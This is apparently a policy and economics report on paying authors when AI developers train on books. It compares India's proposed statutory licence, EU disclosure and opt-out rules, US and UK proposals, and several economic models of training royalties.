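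India's choice of worldwide revenue adds a further problem, because a developer could owe more than it earns in India. At 1.5 per cent, a developer that earns €10 billion worldwide, including €100 million in India, would owe India €150 million, so it would do better to leave the Indian market. If ten countries copied the rule, the developer would owe 15 per cent of its entire revenue, whereas ten charges of 1.5 per cent on local sales could never total more than 1.5 per cent of that revenue.

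Some developers give away their models' weights and earn nothing from them. DPIIT would make the developer ensure that someone pays once a licensee starts to earn money. Open Future would exempt the release of open-source models and charge whoever sells access to them. The exemption protects university laboratories and volunteers, whose models benefit others for free. But a publisher could download such a model, generate a thousand romance novels and sell them. It would apparently owe nothing because it doesn't sell access to the model, even though its novels compete directly with those of human authors.

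Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, two American law professors, propose a tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares. A company worth €20 billion could hand over new shares equal to 1 per cent of its value, or €200 million, without spending any cash. A firm that only makes AI would not have to separate AI revenue from other revenue, and the public would gain if the company grew. A large technology group would still have to work out how much of its value came from AI, and a non-profit developer has no shares to give. Authors would benefit only if the government passed some of the money on to them.

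### Books without a known owner

A statutory licence covers a book even if nobody can find its owner, but somebody must still decide what happens to that book's share of the money. Under the Indian plan, only registered works earn anything. If developers used a million books and the owners of only 200,000 registered, the €135 million in the earlier example would come to €675 per registered book instead of €135. This saves the cost of searching for owners, but those who registered would also collect the money earned by the books of those who never heard of the scheme.

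Some kinds of creative work have no society in India. The central body would hold the money for these works for three years. If no society had formed by then, it would put the money into a welfare fund for things such as shared studios, equipment and training.

Registration also invites fraud, because owners would not have to show that a developer had used their work. The Cyril Shroff Centre predicts "a free-for-all". DPIIT suggests using digital watermarks and similar tools to catch fakes and duplicates, but an AI-written novel may be neither a fake nor a duplicate. At €135 a book, someone who self-published a thousand such novels could claim €135,000 a year. India would pay only for works that were available when a model was trained, but this would exclude new books only until a later model was trained on them, and developers release new models frequently.

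A levy meant to help human authors could therefore pay people to produce AI books that compete with theirs. Sharing out the money in proportion to sales would reduce the problem, since most AI books have few readers. A limit on what one person can receive, like the cap in the UK's library scheme, would also reduce it.

### The publisher's share

*Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration*, a paper from the University of Amsterdam, distinguishes between clearing rights across an industry and paying individual authors. A developer meets its obligation by paying the collecting body. How much the author receives then depends on that body's rules and on her contract. If an academic has signed her copyright over to a publisher, the publisher may register the book and keep the money. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects that in India, large publishers and production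 companies will receive sizeable sums and pass on little of the money.

Publishers have a claim to part of the money, since they paid for the editing and took the risk that the book would fail. The Anthropic settlement and the HarperCollins deal both split the money equally between author and publisher, at least by default. DPIIT leaves the distribution formula to each society, where large members could have more influence than individual writers.

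Open Future offers authors more protection because it guarantees them a share and doesn't let them waive their claim to it. A publisher therefore couldn't demand the money as a condition of publishing the book, but it could offer a smaller advance. If it would have paid €5,000 and expects the author to collect €70 from the levy, it might offer €4,930. How often that happens would depend on how hard publishers compete for the author. For a book already under contract, the guarantee should work as intended.

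### Authors who want to refuse

Some authors object to training itself and would still object if they were paid €67.50 a year. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 88 per cent of respondents to a UK government consultation wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Many respondents were creators, so the figure doesn't represent the public, but it suggests that a scheme with no right to refuse would be unpopular with the creators it is supposed to help.

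DPIIT opposes opt-outs partly because large companies know how to use them and small creators often don't. It also fears that models would become more biased if many owners withheld their works. That worry is reasonable for a publisher with a million titles, which could threaten to withdraw them all unless it was paid more, but it is much weaker for a single novelist, because leaving out one book would barely affect a model. The main burden of respecting her wishes is finding and removing every copy. A law could let individual authors refuse while denying that right to companies, though authors who had signed away their copyright would need a special rule.

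The Cyril Shroff Centre suggests adding an opt-out to the Indian scheme. It expects fewer owners to opt out than under the EU's current exception, because they would give up a payment. Open Future would let owners keep works out by putting them behind a paywall. This suits a novelist who already sells her books, but a poet who publishes on a free website would have to either lose readers to a paywall or leave her poems open to AI training. If many writers chose the paywall, the public would lose free access to their work.

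Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting go further and propose a "learnright", a new exclusive right for authors to license their works for AI training. An author could set a price or refuse. The right would end the argument over whether training is fair use, but it would bring back the cost of negotiating over millions of books. The proposal is better for authors who want to refuse than for those who want a small payment without any effort.

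### Paying for harm or paying for culture

If a levy is supposed to make AI companies pay for a negative externality, its rate should reflect the harm. In an earlier example, society lost $9,000 when a novel went unwritten. Taking that figure in euros, a 1.5 per cent levy that raises €150 million a year would match the harm if training on books prevented about 16,700 such novels a year in Europe. If it prevented only 1,000, the harm would be €9 million and the right rate would be 0.09 per cent. Nobody has counted these books, so 1.5 per cent could be far too high or somewhat too low.

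A levy on a share of revenue would be a poor Pigouvian charge even at the right rate. It would fall on coding assistants as well as novel-writing services, and a developer would owe the same whether it trained on ten books or ten million, so developers would have no reason to do less harm. But they would also have no reason to leave books out, which is an advantage if training is mostly a spillover. Some legal scholars would charge only AI systems that can replace human writing. This would target the harm more closely, but a general chatbot writes both novels and software, so officials would have to decide how much of its revenue to count.

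Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright*, considers whether the Indian payment is really a tax. Economically it looks like one, because a developer cannot reduce it by using fewer works. A tax can be a good way to pay for culture, and taxes already fund the UK's library payments. But if the payment is a tax, the case for it depends on what the public wants to support, and its defenders have to explain why AI companies should pay instead of all taxpayers. They can answer that these companies profit from books they mostly did not pay for, which is an argument about fairness and doesn't require proof that anyone lost sales.

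The two aims also lead to different ways of spending the money. Compensation for harm would go to authors whose sales had fallen, including new writers whose books no model has trained on. None of the three proposals would distribute money this way. India would pay the owners of existing works, Mistral would invest in new ones, and Creative Commons, the non-profit behind many free copyright licences, has also called for a fund, with no individual right to payment.

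A fund could do more for future readers than small payments to everyone. The €135 million in the example could fund 6,750 new books at €20,000 each. Even if authors would have written half of them anyway, readers would get 3,375 extra books at a cost of €40,000 each. Dividing the same money into payments of €67.50 would probably produce very few extra books.

But such a fund would pay nothing to most of the authors whose books developers used, and somebody would have to choose who gets the money. Grant committees often prefer literary fiction to romance and thrillers, two genres in which AI-written books are already selling.

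## What do disclosure duties and opt-outs achieve?

An author can rarely negotiate a fee, sue or claim a royalty unless she knows that a developer used her book, and usually only the developer knows. Kochetkov cites a survey for the UK government in which 22 per cent of artists said their work had been used for AI training and 63 per cent were unsure.

This uncertainty makes it cheaper to copy without permission. Roughly, a developer that does so expects to pay the owner:

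expected payment = chance she can prove the use × chance she then wins × award

Suppose the award is $3,000, about what Anthropic is paying for each pirated book, and an owner wins half the time when she can prove the copying. The developer then expects to pay $150 if she can prove it one time in ten, and $1,350 if a published list lets her prove it nine times in ten.

Owners can sometimes find evidence themselves. In its Munich case, GEMA, the German composers' society, showed by prompting OpenAI's models that they had memorized song lyrics. But this works only for memorized text, and most models have not memorized most books. Getty Images dropped its UK claim over the training of an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

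### What an EU training summary reveals about a book

The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. Both copyright duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

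The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. How much an author can learn from the summary depends on where the developer got her book.

| Source of the book | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Licence from the publisher | Whether the developer has licensed any data, and whether that data is text, images or something else |
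| Printed copy that the developer scanned | A general description of "other sources" |
| Free public dataset | The dataset's name if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the text from such datasets, otherwise a general description |
| Private dataset from another firm | The dataset's name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Website | The site's address if it is in the top 10 per cent by amount of content taken |

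These disclosures would not tell Kirk Wallace Johnson whether a developer had trained on *The Feather Thief*. Even Books3, the pirated collection, could go unnamed because it may be a small share of a developer's data. At 130,000 tokens a book, its 196,640 books come to about 26 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the total if a developer used 10 trillion tokens from public datasets. Developers also report the overall amount of text in one of three ranges. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer with 10,000 books and one with 75 million could report the same range.

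The European Commission argues that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. It recommends that developers tell owners, on request, whether they took material from a particular website. Developers don't have to follow this recommendation, and most novels are not on a website that the author controls. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* says the template should have required precise figures on size, composition and origin where it accepts broad ranges.

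Better figures would still not show how developers make their choices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure will not make firms accountable while their practices and reasons stay hidden. For example, a lawsuit revealed why Meta gave up on licensing, which a list of titles would not have shown.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests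 covered copyright as well as security, but she did not name the firms, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office does not seem to have fined anyone yet.

An author can complain that a summary is incomplete, but the office won't check whether the developer used her book.

Many summaries are incomplete or missing. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an audit by the Dublin research lab AIAL, had found 80 summaries by late 2026. On a preliminary count, the lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that needed one. The lab also grades the summaries for usefulness. It gave a D+ to those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and a C to the one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The top grade, A+, went to summaries from much smaller developers, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

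### Disclosure in the United States and the United Kingdom

California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of the datasets they used. Like the EU rules, it doesn't require them to list individual works. Kochetkov notes that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

Two bills pending in the US Congress in mid-2026 would go further. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's records to learn whether it trained on her works. The CLEAR Act would require a notice for each work used in training, published in a Copyright Office database. The CLEAR Act would help authors more, because they could search one database without first suspecting a particular firm. But both bills are written for copyright owners, so an author who had sold her copyright outright would have to rely on her publisher. The US administration believes that training does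 not infringe copyright and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts.

In 2024 the UK government proposed to allow AI training unless the copyright owner opted out. In its March 2026 report, it dropped that preference without choosing another option. The report warned that an opt-out rule would harm small creators most, because they "are the least likely to reserve their rights". UK law does not require developers to disclose which works they used. The government has promised only to develop best practice on transparency with industry and other experts.

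### How an opt-out works

The EU's text and data mining exception already includes an opt-out, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the exception covers AI training.

Suppose a novelist posts a sample chapter on her website and doesn't want OpenAI to train on it. She, or the company that hosts the site, can edit robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) should skip. She adds an entry for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. When GPTBot visits, it reads the file first and does not collect the chapter.

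Opting out through robots.txt relies on cooperation, because the file cannot block a crawler. *The New York Times* alleges in a lawsuit that a crawler from Perplexity, an AI search company, generally ignores such files. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to obey them.

The novelist also has to name the right crawlers. Many developers train on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web with its own crawler, CCBot. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Among the sites that opted out by naming crawlers, only 18 per cent in Hungary and 53 per cent in Poland blocked CCBot. If the novelist blocks GPTBot alone, Common Crawl can still copy her chapter into its archive, where any developer can find it.

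### Why opt-outs fit books badly

A robots.txt file covers only one website, but copies of a novel can be on many others. A pirate library won't post the author's opt-out notice, and neither will a blogger who quotes three pages. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee considers that the exception never covers pirated copies, so the author shouldn't need to opt out of their use. In practice, a crawler can still copy the book from a pirate library without encountering an opt-out.

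The law requires a machine-readable notice only for works that are publicly available online, so a printed notice may be enough for a paperback. However, *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the directive gives little guidance on what counts as an effective opt-out. A second-hand copy from 2005 has no opt-out notice, and a developer that scans it may not look for one elsewhere.

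Authors who opt out can also lose readers. According to a French competition decision that Kochetkov cites, publishers who wanted to avoid AI training had to block Google's crawling entirely, including for search. Google later offered a separate opt-out, but said it was "only valid for the future" because it could not remove sites from models it had already trained.

A registry that identified works by their text would suit books better. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission says it is finishing a study of such a registry, which would use digital fingerprints (codes computed from a work's content). A developer could check its files against the registry before training, much as YouTube's Content ID checks uploads. A pirated or scanned copy of a registered novel would match even without a notice, though a short quotation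 might not. The registry would not affect models already trained.

### Who opts out and how it changes the data

Only 1.3 per cent of the websites that Lawenda checked had opted out. The rate ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic, and much of the difference came from the default settings of the companies that host the sites. In the Czech Republic, these defaults accounted for 78 per cent of opt-outs. Between 60 and 95 per cent of a hosting company's sites had the opt-out if it was on by default, compared with at most 2.1 per cent if owners had to switch it on.

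Coase's argument implies that the default would matter much less if changing a setting were easy and site owners cared about it. Owners must therefore be either unaware of the setting or indifferent to it. Many of the sites with default opt-outs are online shops, which have little reason to mind if a model learns from their product descriptions. Novelists may well feel differently, but the study suggests that legislators can't treat a low opt-out rate as consent.

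Even these figures may be too low, because Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, which excludes sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains showed that the Slovak list missed about a third of opt-outs.

Opt-outs also change what is left to train on. Lawenda cites a study of news sites in which 60 per cent of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites. Suppose a developer starts with 100 sites of each kind, all the same size, and every site that blocks a crawler blocks this developer's. The developer can then train on 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites, so the share of misinformation rises from 50 to 69 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because many sites block only some crawlers and developers filter out poor material. Still, any loss of accuracy falls partly on chatbot users, who had no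 say in the publishers' decisions, so an opt-out can itself have an external cost. Books could follow the same pattern if established publishers opted out and people selling AI-written books did not.

### The European Parliament's presumption

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to ask the Commission for stricter rules (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under the proposals in its legal affairs committee's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), developers would have to list every copyrighted work they trained on. The EU's intellectual property office could tell owners when their works appeared on a list and keep a register of opt-outs.

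If a developer did not meet these duties, courts would presume that it had used the owner's work unless it proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the owner's legal costs. In the earlier example, an author could prove the use only one time in ten if the developer kept its data secret. With the presumption, she would need almost no proof, so the developer's expected payment would rise from $150 to as much as $1,500. That is more than the $1,350 it would expect to pay if it published a list. A developer that kept its data secret would also face claims over books it had never used. Developers would therefore usually do better to keep good records and publish them.

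That second group of claims is also the main objection to the presumption, because an honest developer with poor records could lose to an author whose book it never used. Axel Voss, who led the committee's work, wrote that legislators must weigh any reversal of the burden of proof very carefully.

The Parliament also opposed letting developers train on everything in return for a flat-rate payment, which conflicts with Mistral's proposed levy. It asked the Commission to look for a way to pay owners for past use. In a statement attached to the report, Voss suggested an interim fee of 5 to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, several times Mistral's rate.

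The resolution is not binding. In its reply, the European Commission defended its template, said it would explore whether owners need other ways to get information, and did not take up the presumption. It then consulted copyright owners, AI developers and others from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to its *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. Its questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. As the word "potential" in the title indicates, the Commission has not committed itself to a new law.

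### Trade secrets and the cost of keeping lists

The usual objection to a full list is that it would reveal trade secrets. Choosing good training data takes work, and a rival could copy the choices. The Commission accepted this objection when it designed the template, which doesn't require developers to reveal the exact mix of their sources. The Parliament's committee replied that merely naming other people's works does not reveal a trade secret under EU law.

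The objection is stronger for a complete list than for any one title. A rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that Anthropic had trained on *The Feather Thief*, but a list of every book might save it months of choosing books. Developers could avoid helping rivals this way by giving the list to a trusted body in confidence. The committee suggests the EU's intellectual property office, which could tell each owner about her own works and keep the rest secret. Kochetkov proposes that an independent auditor check the full records while the public sees only totals.

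Cost is a stronger objection to disclosure duties for web pages than for books. Suppose it costs $1 to identify each work and record where the developer got it. Records for 500,000 books would cost $500,000, a small addition to the $15 million it would cost to scan them, while records for a billion web pages would cost $1 billion. The Anthropic settlement includes a list of about 482,000 titles, so listing books is feasible.

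Any fixed cost would be a greater burden on small developers, and the EU template already lets them name fewer websites. In AIAL's audit, small developers wrote the best summaries. This suggests that the largest firms could afford to write better ones, although a small firm may have less data to describe.

### Training that has already happened

Kochetkov compared 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents issued between 2019 and June 2026, mostly from the EU, the US and the UK. None gives authors a general, binding remedy for training that finished before the rules took effect. Kochetkov also found no rule in force that makes developers disclose each work they used, and none of the documents requires them to measure how much a work influenced a model's output.

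The AI Act covers some older training. Developers must publish summaries of the training data by August 2027 for models released before August 2025. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be too burdensome to retrieve, but they must explain them. A firm that copied a pirate library in 2021 and kept poor records may therefore have little to report about its early models. If it trains a new model on those books, it must describe them under the normal rules.

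### Whether disclosure sets a price

Information about copying is worth money to an author only if she has a right to be paid. Suppose a published list shows that a developer bought her novel second-hand, scanned it and trained on it. Under the ruling in Anthropic's case, that was fair use, so she has no chance of winning and her expected payment is zero, however good the list is. The same would be true in the EU if the Court of Justice decided that the exception covers training and she had not opted out. Disclosure therefore helps authors collect a price that a court, a contract or a statute has set, but does not set one itself.

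Disclosure matters most for claims over pirated books, where the award is large and proof is scarce. It could also help publishers sell licences by showing which developers already use books like theirs. It would matter less under India's proposed scheme, where copyright owners would not have to prove that their work was used.

An effective opt-out gives an author more than information, because a developer that wants to train on her book then needs her permission. But few developers would pay to include a single novel, so a novelist acting alone would usually keep her book out of training without being paid. Neither disclosure nor an opt-out would help a new writer who loses readers to a model trained on other people's books.

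## Which rule do economic models favour?

Several economists have built models to work out whether making developers pay for training is worth the cost. The most detailed comparison is in Peukert's review for the European Parliament, which favours a statutory licence. Other economists favour letting developers train for free, liability after the fact or the EU's current opt-out.

### How books turn into AI that people will pay for

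In Peukert's model, AI is worth more when it can learn from most of the works that exist and when people keep adding new ones. A is the most that any user would pay for a unit of AI use:

A = σ^γ × stock × μ^m

μ = new works / (λ × stock), up to a maximum of 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Share of existing works that developers can use | Depends on the rule |
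| γ | How much it hurts to leave works out | 2.88 |
| λ | Share of the stock's usefulness lost each month | 1.5 per cent |
| μ | New works, as a share of those needed to keep the stock fresh | Depends on the rule |
| m | How much staleness matters to users | 0.5 |
| κ | Competition between AI firms, from 0 to 1 | 0.988 |
| r | Royalty, as a share of AI sales | Depends on the rule |
| τ | Share of the royalties that administration uses up | 10 per cent |

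Suppose there are 1,000 works, and creators have to add 1.5 per cent, or 15 works, each month to keep AI up to date. If they add only 12, μ is 12/15 = 0.8 and μ^m is about 0.89, so users value AI 11 per cent less. If developers can use only 90 per cent of the stock, σ^γ is 0.9^2.88, or about 0.74, which lowers the value by about another quarter.

The royalty pays for new works. AI firms put a share r of their sales into a pool, which covers administrative costs and pays the rest to creators. The royalty can therefore raise A by keeping training data fresh, but it also makes AI more expensive.

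### What a 10 per cent royalty costs

Users buy less as the price rises, according to price = A − B × quantity, where B measures how quickly demand falls. Serving one more user costs the AI firm nothing. The price and quantity then come to:

price = A × (1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

quantity = (A / B) × κ(1 − r) / (1 − κr)

Take A = 10, B = 1 and κ = 0.8:

| | No royalty | Royalty of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
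| Price | 2 | 2.17 |
| Quantity | 8 | 7.83 |
| Users' surplus | 32 | 30.62 |
| AI firms' profit | 16 | 15.31 |
| Royalties | 0 | 1.70 |
| **Total surplus** | **48** | **47.64** |

Users lose 1.38 and AI firms lose 0.69, so users bear two-thirds of the cost. Peukert therefore argues that users, rather than AI firms, mainly pay for copyright royalties. Most of the combined loss goes to creators. Nobody receives the remaining 0.36, which is lost because some people who would have used AI at the lower price now go without.

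Total surplus grows with the square of A, so a rise of about 0.4 per cent in A would offset that 0.36. This figure leaves out the costs of running the scheme and creating the new works. If those costs used up all the royalties, A would have to rise by about 2.2 per cent.

Once the royalty raises enough money to keep the stock fresh, a higher rate adds no benefit in this model. Doubling the rate to 20 per cent would cut total surplus to 47.17 if A stayed the same. Peukert still advises regulators to set the rate slightly too high rather than too low, because a rate that is too low leaves AI with stale data, which harms users more than a small overcharge.

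### The calibrated results

Peukert then fits the model to data, mainly from the experiment that put US consumer surplus from AI at about $97 billion a year.

| Rule | Total surplus a year | Creators' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | About $3 million |
| Licensing market | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Exception (free training) | $79.8 billion | None |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | None |

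Under the statutory licence, creators would receive about $2.2 billion a year but spend nearly all of it on making the extra works, because the rate is set at the lowest level that keeps AI up to date. A licensing market would give them about ten thousand times as much net income, so they have good reason to oppose the rule that ranks first. Users, however, would be nearly $42 billion a year worse off under a licensing market than under the statutory licence. A dollar adds the same amount to total surplus whether a user or a poorly paid novelist receives it.

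Peukert describes these figures as illustrations of how the model works and says they are "not policy advice", although the review's recommendations cite the $14 billion advantage of the statutory licence. A public website lets anyone change the assumptions and see the effect on the ranking.

The totals also seem to deduct administration costs twice. In the licensing market, the gains to users, AI firms and creators add up to $88.4 billion. The published total is lower by $3.8 billion, the cost of administration, but the creators' figure already appears to be net of that cost. Correcting this would narrow the gap between the top two rules without changing their order.

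The royalty that Peukert calls "modest" equals about half of all AI sales, compared with the 1 to 1.5 per cent that Mistral proposed. The rate is so high because the calibration puts US AI revenue at only about $2.25 billion a year. If AI firms sold $50 billion a year, about 5 per cent would raise the same amount.

### What would change the ranking

Free training scores badly because Peukert assumes that it cuts the flow of new works by 21.4 per cent, a figure from the study of Unsplash photographers. With m at 0.5, A is proportional to the square root of μ, and surplus is proportional to the square of A, so surplus also falls by 21.4 per cent. If creators did not cut back at all, free training would produce about $101.5 billion ($79.8 billion ÷ 0.786), more than the statutory licence.

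For books, the evidence so far is closer to that second case, since the number of human-written books has not fallen. Peukert also acknowledges that literature goes out of date much more slowly than news. A model would give bad tax advice if its training data lacked last year's tax changes, but it would still write competent fiction without last year's novels.

The cost of new works is even less certain. Peukert bases it on a study of recorded music that put the fixed cost of producing a song at $1.14 in 2011, or $1.64 in today's money. A novel that takes months to write costs thousands of times as much. The model also scales the stock of works to match what users would pay for AI, rather than counting real works. The $2.2 billion therefore doesn't estimate the cost of producing the missing books, songs and pictures. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would exceed the roughly $21.7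 billion that users and AI firms lose when data goes stale, and free training would be the better rule.

The royalty pool also needs to cover only the works that creators would not otherwise make, but real schemes can't identify those works. A scheme that paid the same amount for every new work would need nearly five times as much money (about $10 billion) and would have to charge users more. India's plan would also pay owners of old works, so an even smaller share of the money would fund new ones.

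The licensing market comes second because of high prices, not missing works, although the usual objection is that developers cannot reach enough owners. Peukert assumes that owners and AI firms have equal bargaining power, which leads to a royalty of over 95 per cent of AI sales. At that rate, the model's formula for participation has practically every owner joining. Real licensing is very different, since creators in the model earn ten times as much in a year as speakers at the UK publishers' conference estimated for all AI data deals since 2023. A single novelist facing a large developer is more likely to have the opposite problem of a buyer that pays too little, which Dai and colleagues studied.

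The opt-out ranks last because it removes works without paying for new ones. Peukert treats this as a separate external cost, since an owner who withdraws a work ignores the loss to AI users. Its size depends on γ, which comes from a dataset of images. Under the DeepMind formula for language models, losing a tenth of the training text would raise the removable error by only about 3 per cent, whereas under Peukert's formula the same loss would cut the value of AI by a quarter. The two formulas measure different things, and opt-outs do more damage when they remove almost all of one kind of work. But a quarter looks high for ordinary text, and a lower γ would bring the opt-out's result close to that of free training.

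New works matter in this model only because AI can learn from them. Peukert's total therefore omits the value that readers get from a book beyond what they would have paid, which was $10,000 in the earlier example of a novel that nobody writes. It also omits the sales that authors lose to AI output. If paying authors saved books that people wanted to read, the case for a royalty would be stronger than these figures suggest.

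### When payment costs creators their customers

Luo and colleagues do include competition between AI and the creators whose work trains it. In their model, a platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, and also sells AI output based on both. A creator's work may not quite suit a customer's taste, but AI can match each customer's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for AI output, and creators can leave and take their training data with them.

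The table applies their illustrative settings to 1,000 customers, with an arbitrary scale in dollars.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of AI output | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's net income | $0 | $712 |
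| Better creator's net income | $277 | $814 |
| Customers' surplus | $621 | $28 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| **Total surplus** | **$5,187** | **$5,443** |

If the platform doesn't pay for training, it keeps the price of creators' work low so that the weaker creator sells enough to cover her costs. Otherwise she would leave, and the AI would get worse. If the platform has to share AI revenue with creators, she will stay even if nobody buys her work, so the platform can raise the price of creators' work and steer customers towards the AI. She then loses all her customers but earns more than before.

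Customers pay for this, as they do in Peukert's model, although here the price of AI itself doesn't change. Total surplus rises by about 5 per cent because more people get output that suits their taste.

The result depends on creators' power to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues note that a platform with permanent rights to past work would have less reason to protect creators' sales. Books are closer to that case, because a developer that has scanned a novel keeps the text whether or not its author writes again. OpenAI also differs from the platform in the model because it doesn't set the price of novels. Amazon comes closer, since it sells self-published e-books and also scans books for AI training, though those authors set their own prices.

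How the platform divides the money also affects whether creators stay. Luo and colleagues find that an equal split keeps the weaker creator on the platform even if her work adds little to the AI. If the platform instead pays in proportion to each creator's contribution, her share may be too small to cover her costs.

For books too, a training fee can replace an author's lost income without winning back her readers, so it only partly compensates her if she wants to be read. Luo and colleagues also take the supply of work as given in their model, and leave open whether creators who live on training fees would keep producing new work.

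### Free training with liability for serious harm

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whether the law should let developers train without permission depends on whether they can negotiate with copyright owners. An early version of the paper distinguishes small models, whose developers can negotiate, from large ones, whose developers cannot. For small models, Gans finds that copyright makes society better off, because a developer can buy a licence and the owner has more reason to produce good work.

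Developers of large models don't negotiate with authors. Under full copyright, they therefore leave the works out of their training data, while without copyright they use everything for free. AI users can then get some of a work's content without buying it, which Gans calls leakage. Authors expect this and put less effort into their work.

Let E be the share of an author's income that she expects to lose to leakage, and let γ measure how much training on the works lowers the cost of building a good model. (This γ is unrelated to Peukert's.) With simple cost curves, free training is better for society if:

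γ > E² / (2 × (1 − E))

If authors expect to lose 20 per cent of their income, γ has to exceed 0.04/1.6 = 0.025. At that value, training on the works lowers the developer's costs by only about half a per cent. If authors expect to lose 50 per cent, training has to lower costs by about 3 per cent. These thresholds are low partly because leakage also benefits people who would never have bought the work.

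Gans then proposes a rule that does better than free training. Developers may train on everything, but an author whose loss turns out to exceed a threshold can claim all of it back. Suppose a book would have earned $10,000 and the threshold is 30 per cent of that. An author who loses $1,000 to AI answers gets nothing, while one who loses $6,000 gets the full $6,000. Authors know this in advance, so they have less reason to cut back, and developers can still use every work.

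In the model, a lower threshold is always better as long as the AI firm stays in business. With no threshold, the firm pays for all the harm it does, which Gans compares to a Pigouvian tax. The threshold exists because assessing damages costs money in practice. The same reasoning explains why the law doesn't charge a teacher who learned economics from textbooks, since one teacher does the publishers very little harm.

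This rule would match payments to harm far better than Anthropic's settlement, which paid the same for every listed title. It would suit a travel guide whose readers now ask a chatbot instead, if its publisher could prove the loss. But Gans assumes everyone can see how much each author has lost. A romance novelist who loses readers to thousands of AI romances that copy none of her text would struggle to show which developer caused the loss, or how much of it came from training on her book.

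Gans also assumes that developers of large models can't negotiate with copyright owners, and the version of the paper published in 2026 keeps that assumption. HarperCollins and Wiley have shown that some owners can negotiate. A developer that wants textbooks from a few publishers is closer to the small-model case, where Gans favours copyright, while one that wants self-published novels is still closer to the large-model case.

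### Whether anyone's book was necessary

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* proposes a different test for who has a claim. An AI output would infringe a book if the model could not have produced that output without the book, whether or not the two resemble each other.

In a simplified example, novels differ only in tone, from 0 for the bleakest to 10 for the funniest, and an AI can write anything between the books it has read. It has read four, at 2, 3, 5 and 9, so it can write anything from 2 to 9. Without the book at 9, it could not go above 5, so that book's author has a claim on everything between 5 and 9. The author of the book at 5 has no claim, because the AI could still write anything between 3 and 9 using the books on either side.

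Once another author publishes a book at 8, the AI needs the book at 9 only for output above 8, so the claim shrinks from four points on the scale to one. The paper proves that if new works rarely differ much from existing ones, the share of output that depends on any single book falls towards zero as the market fills up. If highly original works keep appearing, some of their authors may keep a claim indefinitely. The paper suggests this may be true of literary fiction but not of genre fiction.

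That would leave most romance and thriller writers with nothing. But claims grow when authors combine them. In the example, on its own, the book at 8 has no claim and the book at 9 has a claim on one point. If one publisher owns both, it can claim everything from 5 to 9, because the AI could not write any of it if it had neither book. This supports collective payment, since a group of works can be essential even when each one is replaceable.

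The same paper describes Yang and Zhang's model, in which free training becomes harmful once new human work is scarce. They also consider whether AI output can be copyrighted, which, together with fair use, affects how much new work people supply and how much firms invest in better models. Their result resembles Peukert's, but the best rule changes over time. Free training might have been right when developers first had centuries of unused text, but wrong once they depended on recent work.

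### Studies that favour the opt-out

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council think tank, instead measures the effect on the EU's gross domestic product (GDP). Biga estimates that by 2035, unrestricted training would add €1.2 trillion to GDP compared with a rule that required a licence for every work. The current opt-out would add €942 billion, or 79 per cent of that. Biga considers letting owners refuse worth the €258 billion difference.

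Biga and Peukert agree that free training produces more than an opt-out rule would, but they disagree about what to do next. Peukert would pay creators so that they keep producing new works. Biga's main comparison does not include a statutory licence.

Biga warns that if every owner can veto training, developers will leave valuable works unused, but a statutory licence removes the veto. Biga also says that changing the rules would unsettle firms that invested under the current ones. That is a fair concern, though those firms already face uncertainty while the Court of Justice considers the current exception. A third argument, that early fees could stop profitable AI products from emerging, is weaker against a fee that rises with revenue.

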